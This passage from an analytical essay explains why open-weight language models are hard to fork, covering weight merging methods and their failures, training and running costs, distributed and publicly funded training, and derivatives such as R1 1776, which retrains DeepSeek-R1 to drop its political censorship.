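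A merge can also go wrong without any conflict. Suppose Ben instead rewrote lines 1 and 2 in cents, as 10000 and 1000, while Anna added a delivery charge of 5 euros to line 4. Each copy is correct on its own and Git combines them, but the merged program charges 5 cents for delivery. Anyone who reads the five lines can find the mistake. A test would also catch it, because the total should be 114 euros and the merged program gives 108.06. Software projects usually run many such tests automatically on every proposed change, as the machine learning researcher Colin Raffel explains in *Building Machine Learning Models Like Open Source Software*.

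### Why nobody can review a change to weights

Raffel contrasts this with model training, which typically adjusts every weight at every step. If Anna and Ben each fine-tune a model with seven billion weights, nearly every weight in each copy will differ from the corresponding weight in the ancestor and in the other copy. Under Git's rule, nearly every weight would be a conflict.

Nobody could resolve these conflicts by hand, even with unlimited time. Anyone who sees the discount go from 10 to 15 knows what the change does, but someone who sees a weight go from 0.0213 to 0.0209 cannot tell whether the model has become better at arithmetic, worse at French or neither, because each ability depends on a great many weights together. *Git-Theta* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2023) extends Git to track versions of a model. This helps contributors record who changed what, but a reviewer still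 can't work out what a change is for, even from a complete record of the changed numbers.

People can test a changed model instead of reading its weights, but the tests cover only a sample of what it does. Raffel quotes Christian Kästner, one of the researchers who counted GitHub's hard forks, as saying that the question for a model is whether it is acceptable rather than correct.

### Two correct networks that average to zero

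Software could resolve every conflict automatically by averaging the two numbers. A very small example shows how badly this can go. Many neural networks use a function called relu, where relu(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Network A takes one number x, passes it through two hidden units (units between the input and the output) and computes

relu(x) − relu(−x) = x

For x = 3 this is 3 − 0 = 3, and for x = −2 it is 0 − 2 = −2, so the output always equals the input. Network B is the same network with its two hidden units swapped, and it also returns x. Each network has four weights:

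| | Input to unit 1 | Input to unit 2 | Unit 1 to output | Unit 2 to output | Output for x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| Network B | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The averaged network returns 0 for every input. Both original networks were correct and worked in the same way. They differed only in the order of their units, which depends on chance during training and doesn't affect the output. A layer of ten units has more than 3.6 million possible orders, and the layers of large models have thousands of units.

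Two models that different developers train from scratch will therefore almost never have their units in matching positions. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, note that merging models from different bases requires aligning their units first. In the example, swapping B's units back makes A and B identical, so averaging them does no harm. Units in large models seldom have exact counterparts, so they can only be aligned approximately.

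### Merging models that share a base

Critics sometimes conclude that weights cannot be merged at all, which is wrong. People who fine-tune the same base model all start with the units in the same order, and a short fine-tuning run moves each weight only slightly. They can combine their models with the formula

θ = θ₀ + Σ λᵢ(θᵢ − θ₀)

Here θ₀ is all the weights of the base model, and θᵢ is those weights after fine-tuning by contributor i. The difference θᵢ − θ₀ is the contributor's change, which researchers call a task vector, and λᵢ sets how much of it to keep. Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.56 after training on mathematics and 0.48 after training on code. The changes are +0.06 and −0.02. If each λ is one half, the merged weight is 0.50 + 0.03 − 0.01 = 0.52.

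The base model has the same role as the common ancestor in Git. But the formula computes a value for every weight, even those the two contributors changed in opposite directions, without flagging a possible problem.

Hitit and colleagues trace the practice to 2018, when researchers found that averaging several snapshots from one training run improves a model. In 2022, researchers averaged separately fine-tuned copies of one model and called the result a model soup. Task arithmetic, introduced in 2023, uses the formula above and lets people choose each λ. A negative λ removes an ability instead of adding one.

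TIES, also from 2023, is meant to handle conflicts between contributors' changes. In each layer, it keeps only each contributor's largest changes and sets the rest to zero. For each weight, it then checks whether the remaining changes mostly increase or mostly decrease it, discards those that go against the majority, and averages the others. It does not consider what the weight does.

### How much skill survives

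Merging works best when one organisation prepares all the models that it merges. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, merged specialist versions of its 111-billion-weight model Command A. According to *Command A* (2025), the merged model scored only 1.8% lower on average than the specialists, with code the worst affected. Researchers can also prepare specialists for merging. *Learning Not To Interfere* (2026) reports merges of five specialists prepared this way, in areas including code, mathematics and safety, that averaged 102.9% of the specialists' own scores on one model family and 104.6% on another. A merged model can average above 100% and still do worse in one area, and the method requires every contributor to prepare their model.

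Independent contributors rarely coordinate like this. Hitit and colleagues took four base models and twelve public fine-tuned versions of each, and merged two to twelve at a time. On sixteen general tests, the fine-tuned models scored 1.1 points below their base models on average. Merging two of them with task arithmetic roughly matched the base model, and merging all twelve beat it by about one point. More elaborate methods did no better, and two of them got steadily worse as the number of models grew. Merging therefore recovered something useful from models that were mostly worse than their base, but the gain was small. Because the tests were general, they are also weak evidence of whether each model's speciality survived.

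Merging two models can remove most of an ability that both had. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) tested 22 merges in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, and seven scored far below the base model. Six of those seven combined publicly downloadable specialist models. One of the six merged a mathematics version and a code version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which separately scored 84.4 and 81.8 on GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems. The merged model scored 22.0.

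Lee and colleagues also found a warning sign that they can calculate from the weights in a few minutes. It rises with the spread of the specialists' changes, and it flagged five of the seven failures and none of the 15 harmless merges. They then used it to predict the outcomes of 14 more merges and got 12 right. The closest thing to a Git conflict is when specialists change the same weight in opposite directions, but measures of how often this happens tended to be lower for the merges that failed.

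Their repair method averages the changes and then shrinks them or sets them to zero, more strongly in layers where the specialists' changes conflict. It brought the mathematics and code merge back to 81.4 on GSM8K, but the merged model scored only 30.2 on a set of harder problems, compared with 53.6 for the mathematics specialist. On all five merges that the warning sign had flagged, the repaired model scored about the same as the base. The method therefore protects well against damage, but contributors presumably want a merge to improve on the base.

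Merging also becomes riskier the more training contributors do. Lee and colleagues trained a Japanese and a biomedical specialist further at a higher learning rate (the setting for how far each step moves the weights). Both improved in their own fields but could no longer be averaged safely. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, started from a model that scored 31.3 on average across seven kinds of task. They trained separate copies for mathematics, code, tool use and safety, and averaged the weights. The average scored 36.9 if the copies had received only fine-tuning, but 6.5 if the mathematics and code copies had also gone through a longer stage of training on text from their subjects. In software, a large contribution takes longer to review than a small one, but its size doesn't damage other people's contributions.

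The number of contributors matters as well. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, built 10,866 merged models from specialists in nine subjects. They measured the loss, which is higher the worse a model predicts new text, and found that for k specialists it closely follows

L(k) = L∞ + A/(k + b)

L∞ is the floor, however many specialists are merged, A is the part that merging can reduce, and b is a small correction. If b is zero, adding a second specialist removes half of A, while adding a ninth removes only 1/72 of A. In the experiments, merging six of the nine specialists gave more than 90% of the improvement.

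Merging model weights multiplies each contributor's change by a factor, λ. These factors have to add up to a fixed total, usually 1, so that the merged weights don't drift too far from the base model's. If nine contributors are weighted equally and the total is 1, the merged model includes one ninth of each contributor's change, whereas merging nine programmers' edits to code includes each edit in full.

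Wang and colleagues averaged over many possible groups of specialists, and results for individual merges are less regular. *SimMerge* (2026) compares merges of two, three and four models and finds that performance often drops at three and partly recovers at four. In *Navigating the Accuracy-Size Trade-Off with Flexible Model Merging* (2025), task arithmetic lost 9.2% of its accuracy, relative to the separate models, when the number of merged tasks rose from 8 to 30. Letting the merged model grow with the number of tasks reduced the loss considerably.

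### Reuniting with the upstream

A derivative and its upstream model share a base, so a developer could use the same formula to add a derivative's changes to its own model. The result might well be usable if both models had changed little. But the developer probably wouldn't need to do this, because it could fine-tune its own model on the derivative's data, if the derivative's makers had published it, or copy their method in its next training run.

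Software forks rarely reunite either, even though code is much easier to merge than weights. The io.js developers mainly wanted their reunion with Node.js to give them a say in running the project, and a model developer could give outsiders that say without merging any weights.

### Taking in the upstream's later work

A software fork can copy individual improvements from its upstream if the licence allows it, as LibreOffice did with OpenOffice's sidebar. An open-weight developer usually publishes a complete new set of weights instead. Someone who has fine-tuned the old base model then wants the same adjustment on the new one, and might get it by adding the old difference to the new base:

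θ = θ₀′ + (θᵢ − θ₀)

Here θ₀ is the old base, θ₀′ is the new base, and θᵢ is the model fine-tuned from the old base. This is the merging formula again, with the upstream and the fork as the two contributors, the old base as their common ancestor, and λ set to 1 for both.

Cao, Wu and colleagues tested the idea at Meta in *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing* (2025). They subtracted the weights of the base Llama 3 model from those of Llama 3 Instruct, Meta's own fine-tuned version, and added the difference to the base Llama 3.1 model. This requires no training. The resulting 70-billion-weight model reached, on average, about 95% of Llama 3.1 Instruct's scores.

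| Test, 70-billion-weight models | Llama 3 Instruct | Llama 3.1 base plus the old difference | Llama 3.1 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 82.0 | 81.7 | 83.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 81.5 | 83.9 | 87.7 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 93.3 | 92.3 | 95.4 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 50.0 | 49.8 | 66.2 |
| Using software tools (API-Bank) | 85.2 | 82.9 | 90.0 |

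The 95% is less impressive beside the scores of the older Llama 3 Instruct. The new model beat it on three of the twelve tests, equalled it on two and did worse on seven. A fork that used this method to move to the new base would have performed about as well as it did before. One reason is that Llama 3.1's base scored no higher than Llama 3's on most of these tests. Cao and colleagues suggest that Meta fine-tuned Llama 3.1 more thoroughly, and anyone who reuses the old weight difference misses that improvement.

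The method was also tested on a medical model that outsiders had fine-tuned from the 8-billion-weight Llama 3. After the move to Llama 3.1, the model's score in college medicine fell from 90.8 to 84.4, still far above Llama 3 Instruct's 71.7, while its score for following instructions rose from 52.3 to 75.4. For the developers of a derivative like this one, that is a good result from a calculation that takes almost no compute.

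How well the method works depends on how closely related the two bases are. In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) treated five snapshots from the training of Ai2's OLMo 2 as successive releases and fine-tuned each on mathematics. The last snapshot scored 65.5 on GSM8K before fine-tuning. Adding the weight changes from fine-tuning the snapshot just before it raised the score to 77.1, slightly above the 75.5 from fine-tuning the last snapshot directly. Adding the changes from a much earlier snapshot lowered the score to 17.3, even though the two snapshots had the same architecture and came from the same training run.

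The formula cannot be calculated between models with different architectures, because each number in the change needs a matching number to be added to. A change made for a layer with 5,120 units, for example, cannot be added to a layer with 4,096. Cao and colleagues require the same number of layers, the same dimensions and the same tokenizer, the component that cuts text into numbered pieces. If the new tokenizer numbers the pieces differently, the change meant for one piece is applied to another. Even if the two models have the same shape, a successor trained from scratch may have its units in a different order, as in the example of networks A and B.

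*Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) describes how to realign the units of two models before transferring a weight difference from one to the other. For models with different numbers of layers, it only suggests, as future work, removing some layers from the larger model or repeating the last block of the smaller one.

Fine-tuners who have kept their data and training scripts can repeat the fine-tuning on the new base, which is more dependable than merging. The programmers behind Go-oo did something similar when they applied their set of changes to each new OpenOffice release. Repeating the fine-tuning takes a training run every time, but it works across architectures and carries no risk of a collapsed merge. Fine-tuners can do this only as long as the upstream developer keeps publishing weights.

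### Pooling contributors' work inside a fork

In *A Call to Build Models Like We Build Open-Source Software*, Raffel (2021) proposed that a large community should develop and continually improve models the way programmers develop free software. In a later article, Raffel complains that developers never update pretrained models and that people use each one until a better one appears. If Python had never changed after its first release, it would lack many features that programmers now take for granted, along with thousands of corrections from volunteers.

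Under the proposal, contributors would send small updates instead of whole models. Maintainers would merge these and test each one before accepting it. Version numbers would tell users whether a release makes a minor correction or replaces the whole model. Small updates already exist as adapters, and merging works under the conditions described above. Testing is harder because, to find out whether a change has helped a base model, maintainers might have to fine-tune it for dozens of tasks and measure the results each time, which Raffel expects could be too expensive.

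Raffel also suggested that models could consist of separate parts, so that changes to different parts would not conflict. Ai2 has tried this with FlexOlmo (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, *FlexOlmo*, 2025), which is designed for organisations that want to contribute to a model without handing over their data. Everyone starts from the same public model. Each contributor adds a module and trains only that module, leaving the public model's weights unchanged. Someone then combines the modules into one model, and a small component called a router selects which modules to use for each piece of text.

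In a test with three such modules, for mathematics, code and educational text, the public model alone averaged 36.9 across 24 tasks and FlexOlmo averaged 47.8. Averaging the weights of separately trained models gave 39.6. A model that Shi and colleagues trained on all the data together, with twice the computing effort, reached 51.5. FlexOlmo matched its specialist in mathematics, but in code it scored 17.3 against the specialist's 22.4. Most of FlexOlmo's gain over the public model depended on leaving the public model's weights unchanged. Without that rule, the combined model scored 38.8.

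Morrison and colleagues extended the design to the later stages of training, which teach a model how to behave, but they had to relax the rule that shared weights stay fixed. A module for using software tools scored 20.3 on its task under that rule and 46.4 when some of the shared weights could change. The researchers therefore let contributors adjust the shared weights and then averaged their versions. The combined model scored 49.1, close to the 50.5 of a model retrained on everything. Replacing the code module with a better one raised the code score from 33.4 to 49.9 and barely affected the other scores.

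These results are much better than those of ordinary averaging, and a fork could use the same design. It works like a software project whose members may add new files but may hardly change the existing ones. Each contributor also makes the model larger. FlexOlmo grew from 7 billion to 37 billion weights with seven added modules, and it uses about 20 billion at a time. Improving the shared model requires retraining every module, according to Morrison and colleagues. In both studies one research team trained all the modules, so neither shows whether strangers with different standards could build a model this way.

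The difficulty of pooling work weakens a fork of a model more than the other two difficulties do. Most software forks never exchange changes with their upstream, but a fork can build a product that competes with the original by merging many small edits from its own contributors. Contributors to a model cannot rely on merging, because averaging their weights dilutes what they add if they train a little and may destroy the model if they train a lot.

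A fork's contributors can avoid much of the problem by pooling data and training scripts instead of weights. They can read and correct both, and Git can merge the scripts. Someone then trains one model on the combined material, which gave the best result in Morrison and colleagues' comparison. But the contributors depend on whoever pays for the training run, and nobody can test the combined changes until the run finishes.

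## What it costs to keep a forked model going

A fork whose contributors pool their data and scripts still needs somebody to pay for the training. The cost depends on the fork's goal. Adjusting a large model can cost a few hundred dollars, while replacing it with a better one costs millions. Critics of the comparison with software often treat training cost as decisive, but that argument is weaker for forks that only adjust an existing model.

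### Running the model

LibreOffice runs on its users' own computers, so a new user costs the project almost nothing, but a large model needs expensive chips whenever anybody uses it. At the usual two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes. It needs two H100s, NVIDIA chips that AI companies commonly rent, because each holds 80 gigabytes. In mid-October 2026, an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in actual transactions, and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Running two all year would cost about $48,000 at the lower price. Quantizing the model to half a byte per weight would let it fit on one chip, halving the cost. Even at half a byte per weight, Kimi K2.5, a Moonshot model with 1.04 trillion weights, would need at least seven chips, or about $168,000 a year.

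The fork's organisers can leave the cost of running the model to its users, who rent chips themselves or buy access from a hosting company. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *If open source is to win, it must go public*, consider this cost one of the main reasons why open weights alone will not give most people access to AI. They note that researchers can sometimes get grants to train a model but seldom to run one. A host can spread the cost of a popular model's chips over thousands of customers, but an obscure derivative may occupy its own chips and leave them idle most of the day.

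### Light fine-tuning

The cheapest common way to change a large model is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which researchers at Microsoft introduced in 2021. It leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. A model stores its weights in large tables, or matrices. If W is one of these matrices, LoRA replaces it with

W + B × A

where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which makes 16.8 million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they contain 131,072 numbers, 128 times fewer. Training changes only those numbers, and the result is an adapter like the ones people made for Stable Diffusion.

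LoRA mainly saves memory. Ordinary fine-tuning stores several extra numbers for each weight, such as a running average of its recent adjustments, while LoRA stores them only for B and A. It saves much less calculation, because every training text still passes through the whole model. LoRA also makes an obscure derivative cheaper to run, since a host can keep one copy of the base model on its chips and apply different customers' adapters to it.

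### A worked estimate

A common rule of thumb for the calculation that training takes is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model's parameters are its weights, and tokens are the pieces of text it trains on, each a little shorter than an average English word. Passing one token through the model takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards to calculate how to adjust each weight takes about four more.

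The table applies the rule to a model with 70 billion weights. It compares pretraining, the main stage of building a model from scratch, with a fairly generous fine-tuning run. The chips perform 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about half of an H100's theoretical maximum for this kind of arithmetic.

| | Pretraining | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 15 trillion | 1 billion |
| Operations | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 × 10²⁰ |
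| Chip-hours | 3.5 million | 233 |
| Cost at $2.74 an hour | $9.6 million | $640 |
| Cost at $3.53 an hour | $12.4 million | $820 |

Fine-tuning takes 15,000 times less compute here because it uses 15,000 times fewer tokens. A billion tokens is still roughly eight thousand novels, and many fine-tuners use far less.

The pretraining figure is probably too low. Meta reported using 6.4 million H100-hours to train the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, which would cost $17.5 million at the October transaction price. The rule also covers only one successful run, so it leaves out the cost of failed runs, earlier experiments, staff, and collecting and cleaning the data.

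Reinforcement learning needs its own budget. In this kind of training, the model attempts tasks many times, and a program adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. That budget has to cover generating all the attempts, including the failures, and the computers on which the model carries them out.

### What developers have reported

Several developers have published the computing time or cost of particular runs, mostly in 2025. These figures leave out staff and, in most cases, earlier experiments.

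| Work | Model | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light fine-tuning | s1, from a 32-billion-weight Qwen model (2025) | 7 | about $20 at $2.74 an hour |
| Light fine-tuning | Sky-T1, from the same Qwen model (2025) | 152 | $450 |
| Heavy further training | DeepSeek R1, from DeepSeek V3 (2025) | 147,000 | $294,000 |
| Heavy further training | MiniMax M1, from MiniMax's earlier model (2025) | about 258,000 | $534,700 |
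| New model | Ai2's Olmo 3, 32 billion weights (2025) | 1.4 million | $2.75 million |
| New model | DeepSeek V3 (December 2024) | 2.8 million | $5.6 million |

University researchers made s1 and Sky-T1, and a hobbyist could have paid for either. DeepSeek and MiniMax, both Chinese companies, trained their own models further. An outsider could have done the same with published weights, though few outsiders have the engineers or the 512 chips that each company used. DeepSeek's R1 attracted worldwide attention for its ability to reason, and adding that ability to V3 cost about a twentieth as much as V3 itself.

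DeepSeek and Ai2 both assumed $2 per chip-hour. At the October 2026 chip-hour price, Olmo 3 would cost about $3.8 million, almost twice what the foundation behind LibreOffice received in donations in 2025.

### How much Cursor added to Kimi

Composer 2 is the clearest recent case of an outside company doing heavy further training on someone else's weights. Its maker, Cursor, sells a program in which AI agents write and edit software. At the launch on 19 March 2026, Cursor did not mention that Composer 2 started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. After this came out, Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss", according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said Cursor had used the model under an authorised commercial partnership.

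Kimi K2.5 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only about 32 billion of its 1.04 trillion weights for each token. The rule of thumb applies to the weights in use, so training such a model costs far less than its size suggests. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes how Cursor trained it further in two stages. Cursor first continued the pretraining on a large dataset, mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks in an imitation of its own product, running on hundreds of thousands of small virtual computers. The table gives the results on three tests of programming ability. Cursor ran all three with its own software and wrote the first test itself.

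| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | GPT-5.4 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | 61.3 | 63.9 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 61.7 | 66.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.7 | 76.8 |

Moonshot reports a score of 73.0 for Kimi K2.5 on the last test, so the gain there may come mostly from how Cursor ran the test. The gains on the other two tests are large by either company's figures.

Cursor's Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of the total compute behind Composer 2 came from the Kimi base and the rest from Cursor's own training, VentureBeat reports. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. If Robinson was counting in the same way, Cursor added about 1.7 × 10²⁵, which is 9.7 million H100-hours, or about $26 million, on the assumptions of the worked estimate. This is a rough inference. Cursor used newer and faster NVIDIA chips, and reinforcement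 learning does not fit the rule well. One of those chips, the B300, rented for $10.85 an hour in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

Adapting a model can cost more than building one. By a rough estimate, Cursor probably spent several times as much adapting a model as DeepSeek reported spending on V3. It also added about three times the compute used to train the original model, far above the one-third threshold at which the European Commission treats a modifier as the provider of a new model.

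Composer 2.5 followed in May. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* confirms that it started from the same Kimi K2.5 weights. According to Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026), Cursor's own training made up 85% of the total compute this time, which would put the cost of that training at roughly $50 million on the same assumptions. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% on Cursor's benchmark, compared with 64.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 64.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at their highest settings. It also ranked third, behind the same two models, in independent tests of programming ability.

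Composer has its own name, line of development, infrastructure and team, so it comes closer to a software fork than the typical derivative on Hugging Face does. But Cursor sells access to it without releasing the weights, so other people cannot build on it as they can on LibreOffice.

### Whether fine-tuning is too expensive for a fork

The compute for fine-tuning costs money, but for small changes the expense is not very important. One programmer's annual salary of $100,000 would cover the chips for more than 150 fine-tuning runs of the size in the worked estimate. Maintaining a large software fork takes many such salaries, and the foundation behind LibreOffice spent about €500,000 on employees in 2025. A software fork also needs security fixes and updates for new operating systems. The makers of a derivative have little of this work, because other people maintain the programs that run models.

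Most of the cost of making small changes to a model is labour, as it is in software. The work is mainly preparing data and testing the result, so a volunteer group that can organise that work can keep a fine-tuned model going.

Heavy further training is expensive enough that DeepSeek's and MiniMax's bills would have strained most volunteer projects. Cursor could justify its spending only because it had a product to sell. The software forks of Elasticsearch, Redis and Terraform also depended on companies with revenue to protect, but those companies mostly paid for engineers. At $100,000 each, $26 million would employ 260 programmers for a year, about nine times the 29 people who contributed to Valkey in its first six months.

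Both kinds of training improve a particular base model, and base models age quickly.

### How fast a frozen derivative falls behind

A derivative that its makers finish and then leave unchanged falls further behind closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures an open-weight model's lag from the first day on which a publicly available closed model reached the same score on a combined index of tests. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind by 3 December. Flagship open-weight models have usually started between two and six months behind.

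The lag had to grow from 64 to 93 days, because an unchanged model falls one day further behind every day. The number of days also does not measure how much ability users are missing. Epoch's scores for Kimi K2.5, the base of both Composer models, are more informative.

| Date | Kimi K2.5 | Best open-weight model | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2026 | 148 | 148 (Kimi K2.5) | 154 |
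| Late April 2026 | 148 | 152 (Kimi K2.6) | 159 |
| October 2026 | 148 | – | more than 166 |

Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the October figure in *The Epoch Brief*, reporting two models tied at 166 and two others above them. Individual scores have margins of several points, and Epoch may have revised its scale slightly between the readings. Even so, the gap between Kimi K2.5 and the best closed model roughly tripled in nine months, from 6 points to at least 18. For comparison, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 were 8 points apart.

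Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) allows a similar calculation for the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the same tasks take a skilled person. Mozilla finds that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months, and that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. If a derivative starts at the usual distance and stays frozen for t months, closed models can handle tasks longer by a factor of

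2^((4.4 + t) / 5.5)

This is 1.7 on the day of release, 3.7 after six months and 7.9 after a year. These figures assume that the trend continues, which it may not. The length of the tasks open models can handle has been growing even faster, doubling every 3.9 months, so within about four months the fork's users could probably download a free model that handles tasks twice as long.

The true lag may be longer than these figures suggest. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with secret questions, possibly because developers train their models, deliberately or not, on public test questions. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* also finds a longer gap for computer security than Epoch's overall average of four months. Raschka notes that companies may also have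 stronger unreleased models.

Ageing matters less for some uses. A model that sorts customer complaints or translates product descriptions well enough today will do so equally well next year. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as always catching up with the best closed ones, but also notes that a task becomes much cheaper once an open model can do it. Its *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that companies will increasingly adopt open models for such repetitive tasks. A frozen derivative quickly loses programming customers, though, because they compare the newest products.

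Light fine-tuners can keep up as long as the upstream developer keeps publishing weights. Moonshot released four base models in 2026 (K2.5, K2.6, K3 and K3.1 Pro), and repeating the worked fine-tuning run on each would have cost less than $3,000 in chips if the group still had its data and scripts. Transferring the old weight changes without any training would cost even less but would carry the risks of merging.

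Heavy further training is harder to repeat. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on K2.5 even though K2.6 had come out four weeks earlier, probably because it could not redo months of work in that time. The training did bring a model from January to within a few points of the leading closed models in May, so it can make up for an older base in one field. But Cursor then moved to stop relying on other developers' bases. It said in the Composer 2.5 announcement that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reports ten to twenty times as much as Cursor's earlier models. If the new model uses ten times Composer 2.5's total, it would take about 4 × 10²⁶ operations, or roughly $590 million at October's H100 price. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August, and Cursor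 (2026) listed access to SpaceX's chips as a main benefit.

If an upstream developer stopped publishing, a fork's maintainers would face the same decision without a buyer like SpaceX. They could keep the old base, switch to another developer's, or find the money for a successor.

### Cheaper training

One reply is that training costs are falling, so a successor will soon be affordable. Epoch's estimates support the first part. The first version of GPT-4, from March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train and scored 126. DeepSeek's R1 of May 2025 took 4.0 × 10²⁴, less than a fifth as many, and scored 142. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three months earlier, also scored 142 but took about eight times as much compute as R1.

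The saving came from better methods and data rather than lower chip prices, since renting an H100 in October 2026 cost more than the $2 DeepSeek and Ai2 had assumed for their chips. Some of it may also have come from training on the answers of stronger models, which someone else must have built first.

Lower costs help a fork that wants to match a particular older model. A group content with GPT-4's ability can now get it for a fraction of the original price, or download a better model for free. But leading developers use the same improvements to build stronger models, and a fork that has to keep its users competes with those models. If everyone's methods improve equally, the fork still needs a comparable amount of compute to stay as close to the leading models.

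### Volunteers' machines

Another reply is that people could share the cost of chips by training over the internet. Ordinary training makes this difficult because the chips exchange their adjustments after every step, which takes very fast connections. With newer methods, each site trains its own copy for many steps, and then the sites average their changes. People merge fine-tuned models with the same kind of averaging, but here it happens often enough that the copies stay similar.

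Prime Intellect, an American company, used such a method for INTELLECT-1, finished in November 2024. Up to 14 sites on three continents trained the model at once, with about 100 steps between exchanges. The model has 10 billion weights and was trained on 1 trillion tokens, so by the rule of thumb it took 6 × 10²² operations, about one hundredth of the 70-billion-weight example. Each site contributed a server with eight H100s, not a home computer.

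In May 2025 Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-weight model trained from Alibaba's QwQ-32B. Outside contributors generated the attempts for reinforcement learning, while the company updated the weights on its own cluster. INTELLECT-2 scored at most about two points higher than QwQ-32B on standard tests. For INTELLECT-3, released that November, Prime Intellect started from a Z.AI model and used 512 chips in a single cluster.

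Nous Research, another American group, has been more ambitious about pretraining. In May 2025 it began training Consilience, a 40-billion-weight model, over a network called Psyche, and planned to train it on 20 trillion tokens. That would take 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly as many as Epoch's estimate for Kimi K2.5. In December 2025 Nous released Hermes 4.3, a 36-billion-weight model fine-tuned over Psyche from a base by ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok.

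These projects show that distant sites can train a model together without losing most of their computing power to communication. They are much weaker evidence that volunteers could replace an upstream developer. INTELLECT-2, INTELLECT-3 and Hermes 4.3 each started from weights published by a large Chinese company, and none could have been built if that company had withheld its weights. Averaging over slow connections also does not reduce the total number of operations, and somebody still has to provide the chips.

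### Public money

Tan and colleagues think governments should fund pretraining and also the work of running models, adapting them and collecting user feedback, which companies normally keep private. They cite the French public supercomputer that trained BLOOM, a 176-billion-weight model, and GPT-SW3, which Sweden built because ChatGPT performed poorly in Swedish and other Nordic languages.

The Swiss model Apertus is a closer match to what a fork would need. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025 with its data and training code. Its larger version has 70 billion weights and trained on 15 trillion tokens, the same size as the worked example. A small country can evidently pay for such a run. Mozilla cites Apertus as an example of owning a model outright, not of leading ability.

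Making a model public doesn't ensure that many people will use it. In May 2025, by Tan and colleagues' count, Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) had 6 million monthly downloads on Hugging Face. Ai2's OLMo 2 (7 billion weights) had 29,000, although its data and code were also available to anyone who wanted to fork it.

In August 2025, the US National Science Foundation and NVIDIA promised Ai2 $152 million over five years to build fully open models for science. That is about $30 million a year, enough to pay for the chips for one or two training runs like Llama 3's if Ai2 spent it on nothing else. Cursor's next model would cost about twenty times that yearly amount.

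## Decisions that derivatives can alter after a release

A group that could never pay for a successor model can still change a model a developer has already published. Four of the seven release decisions concern a published model: its built-in behaviour, the versions on offer, the licence and any withdrawal. Outsiders have contested all four since 2024. Their success depended mostly on whether the files they had downloaded already contained what they wanted.

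### Political censorship in DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek trained its R1 model to avoid subjects that are politically sensitive in China. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but when asked about the Tiananmen Square protests, it usually skipped the reasoning and gave a stock reply, and sometimes it refused outright. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) attributes this behaviour to training under state-imposed constraints. In DeepSeek's own app, separate filters also interrupt or overwrite answers on such subjects. These filters run on the company's servers, so the downloadable weights don't include them.

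In 2025 Perplexity, an American company that runs an AI search engine, published a derivative of R1 called R1 1776. *R1dacted* (2025), an independent study of R1's censorship, reports that Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and trained the model further on 40,000 prompts about them in several languages. Perplexity's Hugging Face page for the model, *R1 1776*, describes a test on more than 1,000 examples, judged by people and other AI models, and reports no loss of ability in mathematics or reasoning. The page lists 57,030 downloads in a month and 25 further models derived from R1 1776.

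*R1dacted* tested R1 1776, a derivative of R1, on 10,030 prompts that R1 censors, most of them based on Reddit and Twitter posts. R1 1776 censored none. All the prompts were in English, so the test can't show how R1 1776 answers in Chinese. A model can behave differently in other languages, and R1 itself censored 81% of the same prompts in Korean and 61% in Farsi.

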